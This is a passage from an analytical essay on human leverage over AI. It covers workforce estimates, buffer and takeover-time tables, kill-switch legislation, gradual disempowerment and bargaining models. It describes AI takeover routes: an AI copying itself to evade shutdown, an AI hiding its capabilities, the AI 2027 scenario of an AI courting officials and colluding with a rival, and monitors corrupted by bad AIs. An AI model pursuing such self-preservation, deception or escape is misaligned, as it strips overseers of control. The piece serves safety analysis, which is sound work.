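| Power generation | 0.8 workers per megawatt, the high end for nuclear plants, then four times as many to include power lines and fuel | 100,000 |
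| Chip fabrication | The 135,000 employees of TSMC and ASML, then four times as many to include memory, packaging, wafers and other equipment | 540,000 |
| Mining and materials | Ten operations with 10,000 workers each, a low figure for Rio Tinto's workforce in the Pilbara | 100,000 |
| Total | | 780,000 |

The employment and repair figures behind this table are real, but the multipliers are guesses. Including TSMC and ASML inflates the total because they also serve makers of phones, cars and much else, but the total also leaves out construction workers and most of the companies that supply these industries.

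Including suppliers could greatly increase the number of workers needed. If every ten workers in the table depend on five at other companies, who depend on 2.5 more, and so on, the total doubles to about 1.6 million. If every ten depend on nine instead, and that ratio also continues down the supply chain, the total grows tenfold to 7.8 million. All these people also need food, homes, doctors and schools. If providing for each one takes two more workers, the total is roughly 5 million to 23 million.

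The upper end is close to Cotra's guess, but that isn't strong support, since other multipliers would have given a different result. The count is more useful for showing where the uncertainty is. Fewer than a million people may work directly in the four tiers, and most of the rest supply those people or look after them. If AI direction made workers six times as productive, roughly 800,000 to 4 million people would still be needed. Robots would have to take over nearly all the work to bring that number down to the thousands that worry Cotra.

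Cotra wants someone to replace guesses like these with a detailed map of what people and machines do at every step of AI production. Researchers could begin by finding out how automated TSMC and the power industry are, then track how the number of people involved shrinks over time. She suggests asking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. The work would be hard because suppliers have suppliers of their own, and it isn't clear whether anyone has started.

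A map would also have to record how easily an AI could replace each worker, which a headcount doesn't show. An AI could find a thousand new people to carry boxes within a day, but replacing a thousand people who each know one machine would take longer.

### The trouble with depending on people

People can refuse to work, and how much this hurts an AI depends largely on how long it takes to train replacements. TSMC's early American recruits trained for 12 to 18 months, so a fab whose whole staff went on strike would stop long before newcomers could learn the job. AI guidance might cut the training to weeks for some jobs, as Kaufman hopes. The AI could then replace a few people who quit, but it would have much more trouble if nobody was willing to take their places.

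Secrecy becomes much harder as a group grows. Suppose each person who knows about an AI's plans has a 0.1% chance of revealing them in any given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 a leak is almost certain. An AI using a large workforce in secret would therefore have to rely mostly on people who didn't know what they were part of. Once the AI was openly in control, leaks would matter much less, but workers refusing to do their jobs would still be as big a problem as before.

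Coercion is also weak because careful work is hard to force. A guard can see whether someone is digging, but not whether a technician has left a little dirt inside an etching machine. When a wafer needs a thousand steps, a few secretly careless workers could ruin most of the output. An AI with enough cameras and sensors might catch them, but the workers would know the machines well and could blame many failures on ordinary faults.

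An AI that depended on people for decades would also have to keep a whole society working. If people work for 40 years, a workforce of one million loses about 25,000 a year to retirement, and someone has to raise and teach their replacements. An epidemic, a famine or a civil war could stop the fabs even if no one opposed the AI.

Depending on people would also limit how fast an AI could grow. Raising a new worker takes about 18 years, and Forethought's tenfold gain can happen only once. Robots that doubled in number every year would match that gain in a little over three years and could then keep multiplying.

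## Which step would end human leverage?

People would probably lose their leverage over AI before machines could do every job. An AI that only had to survive might outlast a halt in chipmaking because its existing chips would keep working for years, but it would need power and working robots from the start. An AI that had to keep growing would depend on people until machines could make chips and everything that goes into them. People could also lose control much earlier, because nobody was willing to switch the AI off or because the governments and companies that owned it no longer needed most people.

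### Who could stop an AI, and how fast?

| What people could do | How soon it would hurt the AI | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off servers or cut their power | Seconds, or longer if the site has backup power | Data-center owners, utilities, governments |
| Stop repairs | Days to months for power, cooling and robots; 1–3 years for servers | Technicians, linemen, plant operators |
| Stop making chips | Years | A few dozen specialized companies and their governments |

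Data center owners can act fastest. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a handful of executives could switch it off within minutes, but they would also lose the most money by doing so.

A government that wanted to overrule them would have more trouble. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI's electricity at short notice. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might not know which buildings the AI was running in, and in two recent cases backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials could identify. A more capable AI might already have copied itself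 elsewhere.

Congress may change the law. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before its current session ends. But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off or what would justify using it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that emergency shutdown systems are common at refineries and chemical plants. Unlike a refinery, though, an AI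 can run in many buildings at once.

Texas already has some of the physical controls. Utility Dive reports that a state law requires large data centers on the main Texas grid to accept power cuts when electricity runs short. The state regulator decided in July 2026 that these cuts can exceed the capacity of a generator paired with the data center, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. Lawmakers wrote these rules for power shortages, so it is unclear whether anyone could use them against a dangerous AI.

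Repair workers would find it much harder to act together, because they work for thousands of employers in many countries. If a hundred technicians quit, their employer could hire others. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses game theory to show that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. This happens even if the AI can't do without what they sell.

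Chip suppliers are in a stronger position. Nobody can replace ASML's lithography machines or the Zeiss mirrors inside them, and there are few enough such companies that their governments could plausibly coordinate. The Netherlands already stops ASML from selling its EUV machines to China. This has held back Chinese chipmakers, but they have still made AI chips with older equipment. Halting all chipmaking would be far more drastic, and every company involved would give up its main source of income.

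### Comparing buffers with takeover times

Suppose people stop doing the work in one tier. Let *B* be the buffer, and let *T* be the takeover time, the time machines would need to start doing enough of the work themselves. People have leverage over the AI's survival as long as *T* is longer than *B*. Once *T* is shorter, machines would be doing the work before the AI had lost much computing power.

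The takeover times in this table are made up, for an AI that already has plenty of fairly capable robots.

| Work that people stop doing | Buffer (*B*) | Takeover time (*T*) | Do people have leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing the public grid | Days to a few weeks | 6 months | Yes |
| Looking after the AI's own solar panels and batteries | Years | 6 months | No |
| Repairing robots in heavy use | 1–2 months | 6 months | Yes |
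| Repairing data-center cooling | Weeks, or 1–3 years at a well-prepared site | 6 months | Only at badly prepared sites |
| Replacing failed accelerators | 1–3 years | 6 months | No |
| Making chips and everything they need | 3–6.5 years | 5 years | Only if chips fail quickly |

Even if an AI could take over power, robot repair and server repair equally fast, people would have leverage in only some of these jobs, because the jobs differ in their buffers, meaning how long the infrastructure can keep running after people stop doing them. The AI would have to automate jobs with short buffers before people stopped, but could automate jobs with long buffers afterward.

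A longer buffer also ends leverage earlier. Suppose machines will be able to run the whole chip industry without people in 2040, and the buffer is five years. If the AI could keep learning at the same pace on its own, a halt in 2035 would no longer threaten its survival, even though no fab could yet run without people. If the buffer for the public grid were two weeks, leverage over the grid would last until two weeks before machines could run it.

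But an AI would probably learn more slowly on its own, since it would lose its human teachers and some of its hardware. If the remaining work took *k* times as long without people, leverage would end *B*/*k* years before full automation. With a five-year buffer, leverage would end in 2037 or 2038 if the work took twice as long, and in 2039 if it took five times as long. Lee's argument about tacit knowledge implies that *k* is large. If he is right, people would keep their leverage over chips almost until the fabs could run themselves.

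If everyone stopped work at once, the AI would have to pass all of these tests with the same robots. For example, a five-year supply of chips would be useless if the electricity failed after two weeks.

An AI, or the company that owned it, could also pass a test by lengthening the buffer. If robots could attach new hands but not make them, a robot whose hands lasted six weeks would need about four spare pairs to get through six months. Solar panels and batteries could stretch the power buffer from weeks to years. People could therefore lose leverage without a breakthrough in robotics, through a large order of batteries and spare parts. AI companies have ordinary business reasons to place such orders, and many are already building their own power plants.

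### What if the AI has to grow?

The chip buffers in the table are based on the assumption that the AI would have a serious problem if it lost half its chips. An AI that could manage with a tenth of them would have about 22 years if 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, or about 10 years if 20% did. That might be long enough to learn to make photoresist and lithography machines as well as chips.

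Growth is a much stricter test. An AI that needed more computing power every year would fall behind as soon as it had used up the chips in warehouses, so its buffer would shrink from years to months. How much this mattered would depend on whether it had a rival, since an AI without one could wait. Suppose two rival AIs start with equal numbers of chips. One doubles its stock every year, while the other gets no new chips and loses 10% a year. After five years, the second has less than 2% of their combined total.

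For an AI that had to grow, the last people with leverage would probably be those who make obscure chemicals, precision parts and chipmaking machines. Even their refusal to supply it could take effect slowly if the AI had stockpiled the parts it couldn't make.

### How good a deal could people get?

People with some leverage might still do badly. Mohseni models people and an AI dividing up a fixed stock of resources. Let *x* be the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could keep up without people, and let γ be the fraction that people could destroy if the two sides failed to agree. An AI that doesn't care about people would leave them as well off as before only if

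*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them (*x* = 0.2). If the AI could maintain 90% of its output without people and they couldn't harm it, the right side would be 0.1. People would end up worse off than before AI, even though the AI still needed them for a tenth of its output. If they could also destroy 15% of its output, the right side would rise to 0.25. A deal that left people better off than before AI would then be possible but not certain, because an AI with a much stronger bargaining position could leave them with little more than they would get with no deal.

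1 − θ is roughly Cotra's *h*, the share of output that would disappear without people. In this model, leverage can therefore stop protecting people well before *h* reaches zero. But the model leaves out buffers, so it treats losing a tenth of output tomorrow the same as losing it in five years. It probably overstates the leverage chip suppliers would have in a crisis.

Mohseni also points out that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. People might therefore halt AI development even when both sides would gain from continuing, so Mohseni recommends finding ways to bind an AI to future terms while people can still stop it. People might not know how long they have to do this. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would have a reason to hide its abilities, even if it meant no harm.

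### Losing control while the AI still needs people

In *AI 2027*, people can still stop the AI for months after they become unwilling to do so. Officials agree in 2027 to have an emergency shutdown system for data centers. When researchers at OpenBrain warn that its AI may be working against the company, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

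In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI's successor could plausibly attempt an open coup by December, but people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it gives excellent advice and trades favors. Many of the officials and executives with access talk to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. *AI 2027* adds that the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

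The scenario is fictional, and it would have gone differently if two votes had changed. But the mechanism requires only that leaders fear a rival more than they fear their own AI, not any advance in robotics.

This is why Cotra treats self-sufficiency as what an AI would need to survive human extinction, not what it would need to take control, and argues against waiting for it before putting safeguards in place. She adds that an AI attempting a takeover soon would probably try to make itself more self-sufficient, so people could watch for signs of that. An AI that relied on politics might give fewer such signs, because it could leave people running the power plants and fabs.

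People would also have to compare how long they and the AI could each hold out. If AI ran payments, hospitals and the grid's control rooms, switching it off could hurt people within hours. A halt in chipmaking would hurt the AI only after years, so people would probably give in first.

### Gradual disempowerment

Leverage could also fade without any AI trying to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without them. People visibly steer these systems by voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter even more. Governments invested in schools partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders.

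If AI took over this work, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs that AI was about to take. That would weaken their leverage further, since a society without trained operators couldn't easily switch the AI off and go back to doing the work itself.

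Attempts to fix one part of the problem could worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies and sent the money to citizens, nobody would have to go hungry, but citizens would then depend on the government more than it depended on them.

Some readers doubt that this would disempower everyone. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum, argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned. Most people might lose their influence, but the few dozen who ran the leading countries and AI companies would keep theirs. With truthful AI advisers, they would see disaster coming, and they would be few enough to agree on how to avoid it. The author guesses that a scenario in which every human lost power even though AIs did what their developers wanted is about a tenth as likely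 as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but everyone outside the few dozen could still lose it. The notes also suggest that a gradual problem would leave time to respond, which is true only if people notice while they can still withhold something that matters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios society slides toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People organize, resist and fight over new technology, and expecting powerful AI could be enough to make them start early, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička is surely right that there would be resistance, but whether it worked would depend on its timing. A strike by power workers could be very effective while people still ran the grid, but Kulveit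 and colleagues warn that a government with AI surveillance and automated police might stop protests before they grew.

People could keep the vote after they lose the power to strike. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from the practical ability to change what happens, and people could keep the first after losing the second. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, a country whose voters could still order a shutdown, and whose technicians could carry it out, would not yet be permanently disempowered.

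### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Most people may have more to fear from losing leverage over governments and owners than from losing it over AI itself. Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. He compares citizens to horses, which were no longer needed on farms and in armies once engines could do the work.

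Automation could also shift the balance of power between countries. A small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a far larger one without it. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Governments that feared falling behind would be under pressure to automate even if they cared about their citizens.

Oil is an imperfect comparison. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. Binder doesn't think the bad outcome is inevitable either, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. But citizens would depend on habits and laws for protection, because their rulers would no longer need their work.

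Most people could lose this leverage long before AI is self-sufficient. With AI directing workers, roughly 800,000 to 4 million people, at most 0.05% of the world's population, might be enough to sustain today's AI. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on and stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Well before then, everyone else needs an AI that cares about them. Their fate could depend largely on how the small group treats them.

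### Why leverage might last

The concentration of suppliers is the best reason to expect human leverage to last, at least over an AI that has to grow. Competitors can't easily undercut Zeiss, and an AI might take many years to learn to make its mirrors. But the leverage belongs to whoever controls the supplier. A company that depends on AI chips for its income is unlikely to stop selling by choice, so in practice its government would have to make it stop.

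People could also use force. Large data centers are easy to find from the air, and a solar farm of several square miles is even harder to hide. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers, and armed forces could also attack a rogue AI's sites. In Mohseni's model, force is the only leverage left once an AI no longer needs people. But this leverage weakens as the AI adds data centers. If people could destroy ten, an AI with 20 would lose half of them, while one with 1,000 would lose 1%. Force would also help only while people, rather than AI systems, controlled the weapons.

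Rival AIs might keep one another in check, or compete for human help. Mohseni finds that competition can raise what people receive, but never above the value of their contribution, which falls to nothing as AIs learn to do without them. Rivals might also make a deal at people's expense, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. They design a joint successor that serves their own goals, while both governments believe it will serve them.

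AIs that monitor other AIs have a related weakness. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave a fifth of their resources to people, while bad ones keep everything and use the extra to spread. Monitors catch half of the bad ones and take everything they have. If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, each bad AI that joins the population also makes the monitoring worse. In Mohseni's model, the bad AIs would die out if they started below 60% of the population and take over if they started above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they watch.
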